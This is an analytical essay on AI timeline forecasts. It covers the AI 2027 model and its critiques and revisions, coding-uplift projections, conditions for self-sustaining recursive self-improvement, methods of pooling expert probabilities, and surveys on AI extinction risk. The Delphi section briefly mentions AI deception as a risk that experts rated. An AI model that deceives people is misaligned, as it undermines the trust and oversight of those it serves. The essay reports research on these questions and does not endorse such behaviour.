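Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* offers a more specific mechanism for software engineering tasks whose results are easy to check. An AI system that reliably notices its mistakes and recovers from them can keep going, however long the task is. If a system makes errors at a steady rate and fails when it misses one, catching half of them lets it work twice as long before failing as catching none. Catching 75% doubles the time again, and catching 87.5% doubles it once more. If the share caught rises by ten percentage points a year, the first doubling takes five years, the second takes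 two and a half, and the third takes fifteen months.

A steady improvement in error recovery can make the time horizon grow at an accelerating rate, but not if the improvement slows down. If each year's work only halves the share of missed errors, the horizon doubles once a year. If the system never catches more than 95% of errors, the horizon stops growing at twenty times its original length. Redwood's argument makes acceleration plausible for checkable tasks, but it doesn't establish whether the right figure is 10%, 3% or 20%.

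Another argument for a superexponential trend is that if superhuman AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, its horizon should become infinite. Lifland and Jurkovic raised this argument but doubted it, because METR measures whether a system succeeds, not whether it does better than a person. Human success rates also fall on longer tasks, so an AI system could outperform everyone at every length and still have a finite horizon. By December 2025, AI Futures Project had become more confident in the argument and gave it as its reason for preferring a superexponential trend.

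### Several curves through the same points

METR's eleven historical data points were too few to determine the shape of the curve. When titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three parameters, the fits were almost equally good. One was the AI 2027 type, in which each doubling takes 8.4% less time than the last, and it reached an infinite horizon before 2030. The other accelerated more gently and gave a horizon of a few months in 2030.

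The range widened further under looser rules for deciding which points to ignore. The critique shows six curves, each with a rationale. The fastest reaches both Jurkovic's and Lifland's targets in mid-2026. A constant trend at the recent, faster pace reaches Jurkovic's target in mid-2027 and Lifland's in mid-2029, while METR's long-run trend reaches them in 2031 and 2035 respectively. On the slowest curve, progress levels off at a horizon of ten hours and never reaches either target. These curves aren't equally likely, and titotal endorses none of them. But they show that readers learn little from being told a forecast extrapolates the data unless the forecaster also defends the choice of curve.

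Some of the published material also differed from the code. The forecasting model did not produce the graph with the 15% caption. The graph showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon as 30 minutes when it should have been 15, and it left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which fitted the curve less well. Its makers had used versions of it to argue that new AI systems were matching the prediction. For the preferred method, the write-up presented a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores that reached the level of the best people in 2026. The simulation used dates that the forecasters chose themselves instead of this curve, and Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

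### What the forecasters conceded

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo, and they paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They apologised for the graph and agreed that it did not represent a typical run. They accepted that they should have explained the speed-up in the "exponential" case and the adjusted RE-Bench dates. They also thought it plausible that they should drop RE-Bench from the forecast.

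They also withdrew one argument for acceleration. They had claimed in the appendix that the trend would look more superexponential if it allowed for the shrinking delay between training an AI system and releasing it. As titotal pointed out, allowing for the delay has the opposite effect. If early systems were released seven months after training and recent ones only one month after, the release dates are closer together than the underlying advances were, so progress looks faster than it was.

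The main disagreement was over how much a forecaster should model without data. Lifland and Kokotajlo said they could not yet test every important factor and that an intuitive estimate was better than leaving one out. They have a point, because leaving out AI-assisted research assumes its effect is zero. But a forecast with many such estimates can easily be made to fit what its builders already believe. Lifland said he had tried not to adjust the settings to his existing views but had probably done so to some extent, and he accepted that the number of free settings was a reason for distrust.

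The forecasters had the better argument about the RE-Bench curve. An unrestricted fit put the highest possible score at about the level AI systems had already reached. METR's reference solutions scored twice as high, so Lifland saw no reason to give that fit any weight. The critic didn't believe the fit either, and had used it to show that the upper limits of such curves cannot be determined by fitting them. Lifland conceded that the choice of accelerating curve was fairly arbitrary, though he found the gentler alternative less plausible.

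Lifland and Kokotajlo maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and that their forecast was the least bad one available. Lifland had already put an updated version on the website. Its two methods gave medians of 2029 and 2030, but still gave a chance of roughly 25% to 40% by the end of 2027. Without built-in acceleration of the time horizon, he said, the chance would be significantly lower but still above 10%.

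The research speed-up received the least attention in the reply. Lifland said they had not had time to examine that part of the critique closely, but that the speed-up seemed intuitively reasonable. Six months later, the speed-up turned out to need the largest correction of any part of the forecast.

Kokotajlo has since explained that the team set AGI in 2027 because that was his median at the time, based on general arguments and a crude early version of the timelines model. The finished model served mostly to check whether the date was plausible, and Lifland estimates that it received roughly 5% as much effort as the scenario. Refuting the model therefore doesn't refute the other reasons for expecting AGI soon, but readers who thought the date came from the finished model were mistaken.

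### Whether a later date would have escaped the criticism

The forecasting model would have the same flaws if it had produced an unremarkable date. If the first doubling took nine months and each later one took 5% less time than the one before, the horizon would become infinite after 180 months, in March 2040, which few people would call alarmist. The starting horizon would still have no effect on that date, and a much harder target would still delay the coder too little.

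Nearly all of the critique would apply equally to this moderate forecast, because most of the faults don't depend on the answer being early. The graph would still not match the code, the uncertainty about the 10% would still be missing, and the speed-up would still contradict the modelers' own view of the recent past. A reader who discounted the original because 2027 sounded extreme would have distrusted it the right amount for a poor reason, and would have accepted the 2040 version without checking it.

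The critique doesn't support a particular later date either, since titotal argued for more uncertainty and declined to offer a replacement forecast. But the corrections that followed mostly moved the date later, which suggests that people who already found the early result believable had not scrutinized it enough. An unusually early date is a good reason to look harder for mistakes, as long as reviewers also count mistakes that made the date too late.

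### The December 2025 revision

Lifland's first revision, dated May 2025, had moved the time-horizon method's median from August 2027 to February 2029. The largest change, which added 13 months, was to the model's structure, because the original had not properly allowed for diminishing returns, the tendency of each further improvement in algorithms to require more research than the last. Lifland also added uncertainty to the 10% and let the acceleration begin at a later, randomly chosen horizon, where he thought the argument for acceleration was stronger.

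In December the group replaced the whole calculation. The new forecasting model links time horizons to effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Its projected trend can therefore slow if computing power or staff grow less quickly. With Lifland's median settings, it put the superhuman coder in December 2031. The old calculation gave January 2027 or September 2028, depending on the version of the growth curve, so the new date is nearly five years or a little over three years later.

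AI Futures Project divided the five-year difference by cause. About two years came from a smaller estimated effect of AI on research before full coding automation, partly because the old model had not allowed for diminishing returns and partly because the group lowered its estimates of how much AI systems would help along the way. A bug in the old interpolation explained about half of the reduction in those estimates. Another year came from recognising that researchers need computing power for experiments as well as labour. Changes to inputs accounted for the remaining two years, about one for slower growth in computing power and staff and one for other settings. Only 0.6 years came from time horizons having grown more slowly than expected. The group said that better modelling had changed its view more than new evidence about AI had.

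The rebuilt model kept the disputed curve. Kokotajlo reported that when he replaced it with an ordinary exponential and left his other settings alone, the milestone, now called an automated coder, arrived five years later, in 2034. With a more recent doubling time of about four months, the exponential version gave 2030. A reader who made the curve exponential on the project's website got 2042. A careful forecaster using this model could still expect automated coding around 2030 or much later, depending on an assumption that the data couldn't settle.

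### The 2026 updates

The next update, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from April, moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's by a similar amount, but apparently left the model's structure unchanged. The milestone is now the point at which a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The calculation was still based on time horizons until August.

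In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledged that basing forecasts on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder needed, or whether any finite one would be enough, and disagreement about superexponential growth could produce vastly different dates. Critics had been making both complaints since 2025. The group kept time horizons as one of three methods and added forecasts based on company revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work.

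Uplift became the group's preferred method. Its simple version assumes that the gain from AI, which is the uplift u minus 1, doubles at a constant rate. If u₀ is today's uplift and d the doubling time, then

u(t) = 1 + (u₀ − 1)·2^(t/d)

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the automated coder milestone. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the milestone in May 2028. The full forecasting model still lets growth speed up as the milestone approaches, but the group says this acceleration matters much less than it did with time horizons.

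The new inputs also have problems. In surveys, Anthropic employees' estimates of their uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months, or about three and a half after correcting for Mythos being above the company's earlier trend. The group thinks employees probably overestimate their uplift, and Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months partly out of respect for colleagues who believed growth was slower. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought that developers who benefited most from AI were less likely to take part.

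Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him basically the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement shows that his date no longer depends on the superexponential time-horizon curve. But it's weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because he chose the settings for every method and all three feed into the same larger model. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* mentions possible unconscious bias towards existing views. Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, found his results overconfident and lowered the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

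From August, the group's dates assume that development goes as fast as technically possible. Earlier forecasts had been unclear about this assumption, so a reader comparing old and new dates could mistake a change in the question for a change of opinion.

The Q3.5 update followed on 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, reports its consensus as a "superhuman AI researcher" sometime in 2027 if development continues on its current path. In the December forecasting model, that term means a system that can carry out all AI research without people, which is harder than automating the coding. A date in 2027 is a large move from Kokotajlo's simple August estimate of May 2028 for coding alone. Wennerberg doesn't say how much of the move came from new evidence and how much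 from new modelling, and the same group had already shown that changing its calculations could shift its forecasts by years, so the update shouldn't count as independent confirmation of the original scenario.

### Feedback that may not sustain itself

All of these forecasting models let AI speed up AI research, but they differ on whether the process could continue without outside help. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes feedback loops from self-sustaining acceleration, which people often conflate. A feedback loop exists whenever a system's output today becomes one of its inputs tomorrow, and AI has had such loops for a long time. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if AI systems can keep progress accelerating with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Some writers have treated full automation of AI research as sufficient for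 this, but the paper derives a separate condition.

When AI automates research, progress accelerates only if the pace of research grows faster than the amount of research each new doubling of capability requires. Suppose automated researchers do research twice as fast each time AI capability doubles. If the next doubling requires one and a half times as much research as the last, it takes 0.75 times as long, and progress accelerates. If it requires three times as much, it takes 1.5 times as long, and progress slows even though machines do all the work.

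As with time horizons, if the first doubling takes time T and each later one takes b times as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, T/(1 − b), provided that b is below 1. In the original AI 2027 forecast of what would follow full automation, b was about 0.7. In the December 2025 forecasting model, the comparable median was 1.2, so each doubling took 20% longer than the one before. That figure covers only improvements in research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, and not growth in computing power. In 38% of the simulations, b was below 1. On median settings, then, better research taste alone could not sustain an intelligence explosion, even in a model built by the group most associated with the idea.

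METR thinks AI probably caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. This is evidence of strong feedback, but it doesn't show that the acceleration would sustain itself, since nobody held the company's staff or computing power fixed. thezvi goes further, saying that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though bottlenecks could still appear. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would have been the most useful evidence on this point.

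### Varying the disputed assumption

Someone who suspects that an assumption has produced an extreme result can change that assumption and rerun the model. It helps to write down the conclusion being tested first, because a change may overturn "sometime in 2027" but not "before 2031". The tests should cover values that an informed critic would defend, including removing the disputed effect. They should also change some assumptions together, in case they reinforce one another.

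The August uplift formula is simple enough to test by hand. Each row below changes one of Kokotajlo's median estimates, with time counted from mid-August 2026.

| Estimate changed | Months to an automated coder | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift needed is 32, not 20 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 10 months | 42 | March 2030 |
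| Present uplift is 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift is 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |

The model predicts an automated coder before 2031 in every row of the table, but before the end of 2028 in only half of them, counting the unchanged row. Combining the two slowest estimates, a present uplift of 1.04 and a doubling time of ten months, gives early 2034, so even the 2031 conclusion fails if both are right. Uncertainty about the target, which was a major problem with time horizons, now moves the date by less than four months. Present uplift and its growth rate matter much more, and researchers can measure both before the milestone is reached.

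Every row is still based on the assumption that uplift will keep doubling. A sceptic may expect it to level off at 5, perhaps because programmers will spend most of their time deciding what to build or waiting for experiments. The forecast event then never happens, as on the slowest of the six time-horizon curves. Changing the numbers in a formula cannot test the formula itself, so the sceptic and the forecaster would have to argue about whether this bottleneck will occur and look for signs of it in the next uplift measurements.

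## One forecast far from the rest of the group

An official who needs an AI forecast usually has several and wants one number. How the official combines them can determine how much an unusual forecast affects that number. Suppose a ministry asks five sources how likely an AI system is to complete a month-long programming project by the end of 2028, and they answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%.

### Four ways to pool the answers

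The simplest pooled forecast is the mean, (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n, which is 15.6% here. The highest forecast alone accounts for 12 of those points. The median, or middle forecast, is 5%. A trimmed mean drops the k highest and k lowest forecasts and averages the remaining n − 2k. With k = 1, that leaves 2%, 5% and 10%, which average 5.7%.

The fourth method works with odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 60% is 1.5 and 10% is about 0.11. The geometric mean of odds multiplies the n odds together and takes the nth root:

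O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

Converting back with p = O/(1 + O) gives about 6.6%. The table shows what happens to each result when one answer changes.

| Method | Original five | 60% becomes 95% | 1% becomes 0.01% | 60% left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 15.6% | 22.6% | 15.4% | 4.5% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% | 3.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 5.7% | 5.7% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.6% | 10.6% | 2.7% | 3.2% |

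The highest forecast could have been anything from 10% to 100% without changing the median or the trimmed mean. The geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to extreme forecasts, whether high or low. One very confident sceptic cuts it by more than half but barely changes the ordinary mean.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) recommends using the geometric mean of odds only if extreme forecasts should be taken at face value. A single answer of 0% forces the result to zero, however confident everyone else is that the event will happen. Adamczewski couldn't use the method when he reanalysed a survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, because too many of the probability curves fitted to the researchers' answers reached practically 0 or 1. He could have replaced the most extreme values with milder ones, a procedure called winsorizing,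 but the choice of cut-off would have largely determined the result.

The right method depends on why the answers differ. If the five sources are making noisy estimates of the same thing, like five people guessing the weight of a parcel, the 60% is probably a large error and the median is a good protection against it. But they may be using rival theories. One may expect each doubling of the time horizon to take less time than the last, for example, while the others expect steady growth. If exactly one theory is right and w₁ to w₅ are the probabilities of each being right, the probability of the event is

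w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₅p₅

Equal weights give the ordinary mean, 15.6%. If the ministry gives the source with the highest forecast only a 5% chance of being right and divides the remaining 95% equally among the others, the weighted mean is still 7.3%, and 3 percentage points of that come from the highest forecast. Leaving that source out gives it a weight of zero, which requires a stronger reason than thinking it is probably wrong.

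### Trimming and extremizing

Some evidence supports trimming. Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl (2014), in *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem*, studied pools in which each forecaster gives a whole distribution. When forecasters disagree widely, the averaged distribution tends to be too spread out, and dropping the outermost forecasts improves it. But when forecasters are overconfident and resemble one another, the average is too narrow, so the paper recommends dropping the moderate forecasts and keeping the extremes. Trimmed pools could outperform the plain average on surveys of professional economic forecasters in the United States and Europe.

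Economic forecasters find out within a year or two how far off they were, so researchers can see which kind of trimming helps, but nobody can yet do this for AGI forecasts. Trimming both ends also has a lopsided effect on small probabilities. In the ministry's example, the lowest answer is four points below the median and the highest is 55 above it, so removing both lowers the mean by almost ten points.

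Extremizing pushes a pooled probability further from 50%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron et al., 2014) explains why this can help. Near 0% or 100%, random errors can be larger towards 50% than away from it, so they pull the mean towards the middle. Forecasters who know only part of the evidence also tend to give probabilities closer to 50%, although the group knows more than any member. The usual correction raises the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, the 6.6% from the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.9%.

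That result depends on taking 50% as the natural starting point. Suppose five analysts each begin with a 10% probability, and each then sees a test result that is three times as likely if the event is coming. Each analyst now forecasts 25%, and every pooling method gives 25% before extremizing. If they saw five separate results, the combined odds should be 1/9 × 3⁵, or 27 to 1, which is a probability of 96%. If they all saw the same result, 25% is correct. Extremizing away from 50% with a = 1.5 would give 16%, which is too low in both cases.

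One can instead extremize away from the probability the forecasters started with. If the ministry's five sources all started at 1%, the same power of 1.5 raises the pooled forecast from 6.6% to 15.9%. The correction can therefore make an alarming forecast much more or much less alarming, depending on the starting probability, which nobody has agreed on. Researchers choose the power a by checking old forecasts against outcomes. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that AGI forecasting lacks the resolved forecasts this would need.

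### When agreement counts for less

In an earlier example, one forecaster said 2028 and nineteen colleagues said 2035 or later. Nineteen to one sounds decisive, but the colleagues may all have read the same report. If their errors are equally large on average and any two have a correlation of ρ, then n forecasts are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the nineteen are worth 1.9. Recruiting a thousand more like them would not bring the total above 2.

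This changes how much weight the lone forecaster should get. If her errors are about as large as the other nineteen forecasters' but unrelated to them, the most accurate weighted average gives her 34% of the weight, compared with 5% in a simple average. If the nineteen average 2036, this moves the combined date from the second half of 2035 to early 2033. If her errors are typically twice as large as theirs, her weight falls to about 12%. Her weight therefore depends on both her track record and the number of separate sources behind the majority.

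AI systems are an unusually clear example of forecasters who agree without being independent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) surveyed 241 language models from 33 developers on the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%.

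Kauk does not regard the 241 answers as independent judgements. They probably reflect published surveys and other writing in the training data, as well as how developers trained the systems to behave well. About 18% of the systems' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Newer systems agreed with each other more closely than older ones did, but their estimates were no higher or lower on average. A pooled forecast that counted each system as a separate expert would be near 10%, almost regardless of what a handful of human forecasters added.

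Different methods can also share sources. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys, prediction markets and forecasting models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier AGI dates. They think this strengthens the signal because the methods are independent, though they warn that all three have significant limitations. A projection of computing power can be wrong without affecting a survey, but survey respondents and market traders can read the same projections and react to the same product launches. A shift in all three is therefore better evidence than a shift in one, but probably not three times as good.

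### What the median leaves out of AI surveys

AI Impacts has run the best-known survey of AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of the third round, which had 2,778 participants who had published at leading AI conferences or journals. Their answers about extinction or disempowerment had a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%, very close to those of the ministry's invented five. A newspaper could have truthfully reported that the typical researcher gave 5% or that researchers gave 16% on average, and readers would have come away with very different impressions.

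Researchers answered the fourth round in December 2024, but the results did not appear until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the mean had risen only slightly, to 18.3%, while the median had doubled to 10%. The doubling makes the change look larger than it was, because 51% of respondents across three versions of the question gave at least 10%. If two in every hundred had answered a little lower, the median would have dropped below 10%.

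In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of researchers in the same survey gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything, which leaves an outsider with no consensus to follow. That fairly describes the numbers, but at least three quarters of the researchers gave 1% or more, so the survey doesn't support treating the possibility as a worry of only a few extreme forecasters. It also doesn't establish that 10% is right, since the researchers have no record of similar events to learn from.

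AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received responses from about 10%. Portfolio reports that the sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies because those companies now publish less.

A forecast date depends as much on how the question is worded as on who answers it. In its survey, AI Impacts asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and separately when they will be able to do every occupation. In the latest round, the pooled forecast reached a 50% chance in 2042 for tasks and in 2098 for occupations, a gap of 56 years between two questions that sound almost the same. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large, though differences in definitions and wording may explain part of it.

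Even for the same milestone, researchers give earlier dates when asked for a year than when asked for a probability. In Adamczewski's tables for the 2023 round, those asked for the year by which there was a 50% chance of all tasks being automated gave a median of 20 years. Those asked for the chance within a fixed number of years gave a median of 30% for 20 years and reached 50% only at 40. Comparing an early forecast with "the expert median" therefore requires knowing which question the experts answered.

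These surveys also contain extreme answers on the slow side. For the 50% date for all occupations, the median answer was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 because a few respondents entered enormous numbers. The median is clearly better here, since a year has no upper limit and one careless or defiant answer can outweigh thousands of others. A single respondent has much less influence on an average of probabilities, because no answer can exceed 100%.

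Adamczewski combined the questions about tasks and occupations and used the median forecast. This gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, but the middle half of researchers' forecasts ranged from 1% to 60%. He recommends publishing that range along with the pooled figure. He is very unsure whether the median is better than the mean. Using the median lowers the probability of early automation and raises the probability of automation by some distant date, so the result looks more certain than the average of everyone's forecasts.

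Adamczewski found that researchers' probabilities for automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100 formed one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. When answers split this way, one person can swing the median. If six people say 2% and five say 98%, the median is 2%. If one of the six switches to 98%, the median becomes 98%, while the mean moves only from 46% to 54%. Nobody in the group holds a view near either mean, and which camp counted as the outliers would depend on one person's answer.

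### The Delphi study

A Delphi study tries to narrow such disagreements by letting experts see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study run between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. The experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy.

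The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations and governments added no new AI safeguards. The average estimate for dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception or weapons development, was 21.5%. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, that average fell to 12%, but all 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm.

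The typical expected-harm score was around "substantial", which on the deaths and injuries scale means between 1 and 99 casualties. Someone who reported only that score would miss the large probability the panel gave to outcomes at least ten thousand times worse. It would also be a mistake to quote the 21.5% as if most experts had chosen something close to it, because it is a mean, and Saeri and colleagues found the sharpest disagreement over this probability. If a quarter of the panel had answered 70% and the rest about 5%, the mean would have been about the same. The published interval, from 16.9% to 26.4%, describes uncertainty about the panel's average and is a poor guide to how far apart its members were.

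The averages may be too high. Experts could nominate themselves and rated only risks in their own fields, which they may worry about more than other people do. Specialists also often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with proven records do. The final answers are less independent because everyone had seen the group's earlier ones. The $100 billion threshold is far easier to reach than extinction, so these probabilities are not directly comparable with the AI Impacts results.

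### Climate models that warmed too much

The closest precedent for the AI debate is climate scientists' decision about how to treat their most extreme models. A climate model is a computer simulation of the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice. Research groups around the world run the same experiments on their models and compare the results in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project. Its sixth round, CMIP6, supplied simulations for the 2021 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

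The standard measure for comparing climate models is equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles and stays doubled. Zelinka and colleagues (2020), in *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models*, found values from 1.8 to 5.6 °C in 27 models, with ten above 4.5 °C. Sensitivity was higher than in the previous round of models mainly because, in the newer simulations, low clouds outside the tropics shrank or reflected less sunlight as the planet warmed.

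Distance from the average would have been a poor way to find the faulty models. The 27 models averaged about 3.9 °C, and the coolest was further from that average than the hottest. More than a third of them ran hot, which also raised the average. The models weren't all independent, either. Two of the hottest, Britain's HadGEM3 and UKESM1, share most of their physics, so their agreement was partly one result counted twice.

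The IPCC assessed climate sensitivity from other evidence: the physics of clouds and other feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century, and past climates such as the last ice age. Its best estimate was 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. For its projections of global temperature, the IPCC adjusted the simulations by how well they reproduced observed warming and combined them with simpler models set to match its sensitivity estimate, instead of simply averaging the models as before.

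A climate model that responds too strongly to carbon dioxide can still reproduce the total warming of the twentieth century if it also exaggerates the cooling effect of aerosols, pollution particles that reflect sunlight. Recent decades are a better test because global aerosol cooling stopped growing as quickly while carbon dioxide kept rising, so an oversensitive model tends to warm too fast. The ice age is another test. The American model CESM2, whose sensitivity is above 5 °C, simulated an ice age much colder than the geological evidence indicates.

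Many researchers nevertheless went on averaging all the CMIP6 models equally. Hausfather, Marvel, Schmidt and colleagues objected to this in *Climate simulations* (*Nature*, 2022) and proposed using only models whose transient climate response falls within the IPCC's likely range of 1.4 to 2.2 °C. This response is the warming reached when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year for about 70 years. Alternatively, researchers can study what the world looks like at 2 °C of warming, whenever that happens. A hot model may reach 2 °C too early but still simulate rainfall at that temperature well, so this approach keeps its useful results.

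The hot models no longer influenced the IPCC's central estimate, but the IPCC kept them in its assessment and still treated high warming as a risk. It concluded that a climate sensitivity above 5 °C was unlikely but could not be ruled out, and it described the consequences of warming beyond its very likely range in separate low-likelihood storylines.

The 1.4 to 2.2 °C screen excludes climate models that warm too little as well as those that warm too much. In *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint for low climate sensitivity models* (*Science*, 2025), Myhre and colleagues tested the models that warm too little against satellite measurements of the difference between the energy Earth absorbs from the Sun and the energy it sends back to space, which grew between 2001 and 2023. Models with low sensitivity, especially below 2.5 °C, failed to reproduce the trends in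 reflected sunlight and outgoing heat. This result is less firm than the case against the hottest models, because two decades is a short record and natural swings in the climate affect it. But in both cases, the models failed because they didn't match measurements.

AI forecasters can run smaller tests of the same kind, though they don't have a century and a half of temperature records or an ice age to check against. For example, titotal ran the AI 2027 research speed-up backward and found that it implied a much larger recent gain than one of the forecasters had estimated. That mismatch was a good reason to reduce the speed-up, whatever date the forecast gave.

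The same test applies to the slowest of titotal's six curves, which has a ceiling of ten hours. METR's later estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview are both above that ceiling. The interval for Mythos starts a little below it, so the measurements don't quite rule out a ten-hour limit, but anyone who still expects one has to explain why both estimates are too high.

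## How forecasts once called extreme turned out

The best general reason to discount a forecast of drastic change is probably that drastic changes are rare. Such a forecast starts with a low prior probability, the probability it should have before anyone looks at the specific evidence, and the forecaster has to supply enough evidence to raise it. This reason doesn't depend on finding a fault in any measurement or forecasting model.

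Williams argued in November 2026 against what he calls the superintelligence perspective. People who hold it expect AI systems to automate most AI research within a few years, far exceed the most capable humans soon afterwards, and change the world much faster than electricity or the internet did. He objects that this would be the largest and fastest transformation in history, and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He is broadly sympathetic to this scepticism but doesn't think it settles the matter. He thinks the record of AI capability forecasts favours the people he affectionately calls crazy over many of their critics.

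### How a record should change a low probability

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. In terms of odds, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if it is false)

A claim with a 1% probability has odds of 1 to 99. If a result is five times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, it raises the odds to 5 to 99, a probability of about 4.8%. Three such independent results bring the probability to 56%. A low prior is therefore an obstacle, but a modest amount of good evidence can overcome it.

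The evidence has to be something the rival views disagreed about. Suppose someone in 2022 considers three possible futures, and AI systems then pass a series of hard tests much earlier than most people expected. The numbers below are invented.

| View | Probability in 2022 | Chance of these results if the view is right | Probability afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI progress soon stalls | 60% | 2% | 9% |
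| AI improves quickly but changes the world gradually | 39% | 30% | 88% |
| Superintelligence arrives within a few years | 1% | 40% | 3% |

The test results triple the probability of early superintelligence, but only to 3%. Nearly all the probability lost by the stall scenario goes to fast progress with gradual change, which is close to what Williams finds plausible. A surprising test score is strong evidence against the expectation that AI would stop improving, but much weaker evidence about what happens to the world once AI has improved.

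Someone who gives an event a low probability should also doubt that they will later raise it much. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that anyone who gives AI doom a 1% chance should think it less than 50% likely that they will ever reach 2%, and less than 10% likely that they will ever reach 10%. This is because today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold later. If there were a 20% chance of reaching 10%, that alone would justify 2% today. Carlsmith thinks some reasonable views do predict growing worry, but in general, a sceptic who repeatedly has to raise an estimate should suspect that it started too low.

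### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were subject experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, mainly on geopolitical questions. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives for participants to be accurate and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

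By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Three AI questions were about scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth was about when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

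| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. By Bayes' rule, the gold medal alone favours the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by a factor of 8.6/2.3, or 3.7. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives about 65, but that assumes the results were independent. They all depended on the same general improvement in AI, so the true factor is probably much lower.

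On climate technology, the forecasts of faster change were less accurate. The median expert predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Trusting whichever group predicted faster change, as the AI results might suggest, would have led to large errors on these questions.

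Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual participants were no more accurate than two very simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. This is good evidence for Williams's starting point, since expecting nothing unusual works well over a mixed set of questions. But it works badly for AI test scores, which were rising quickly, so the two simple rules lead to very different forecasts for them.

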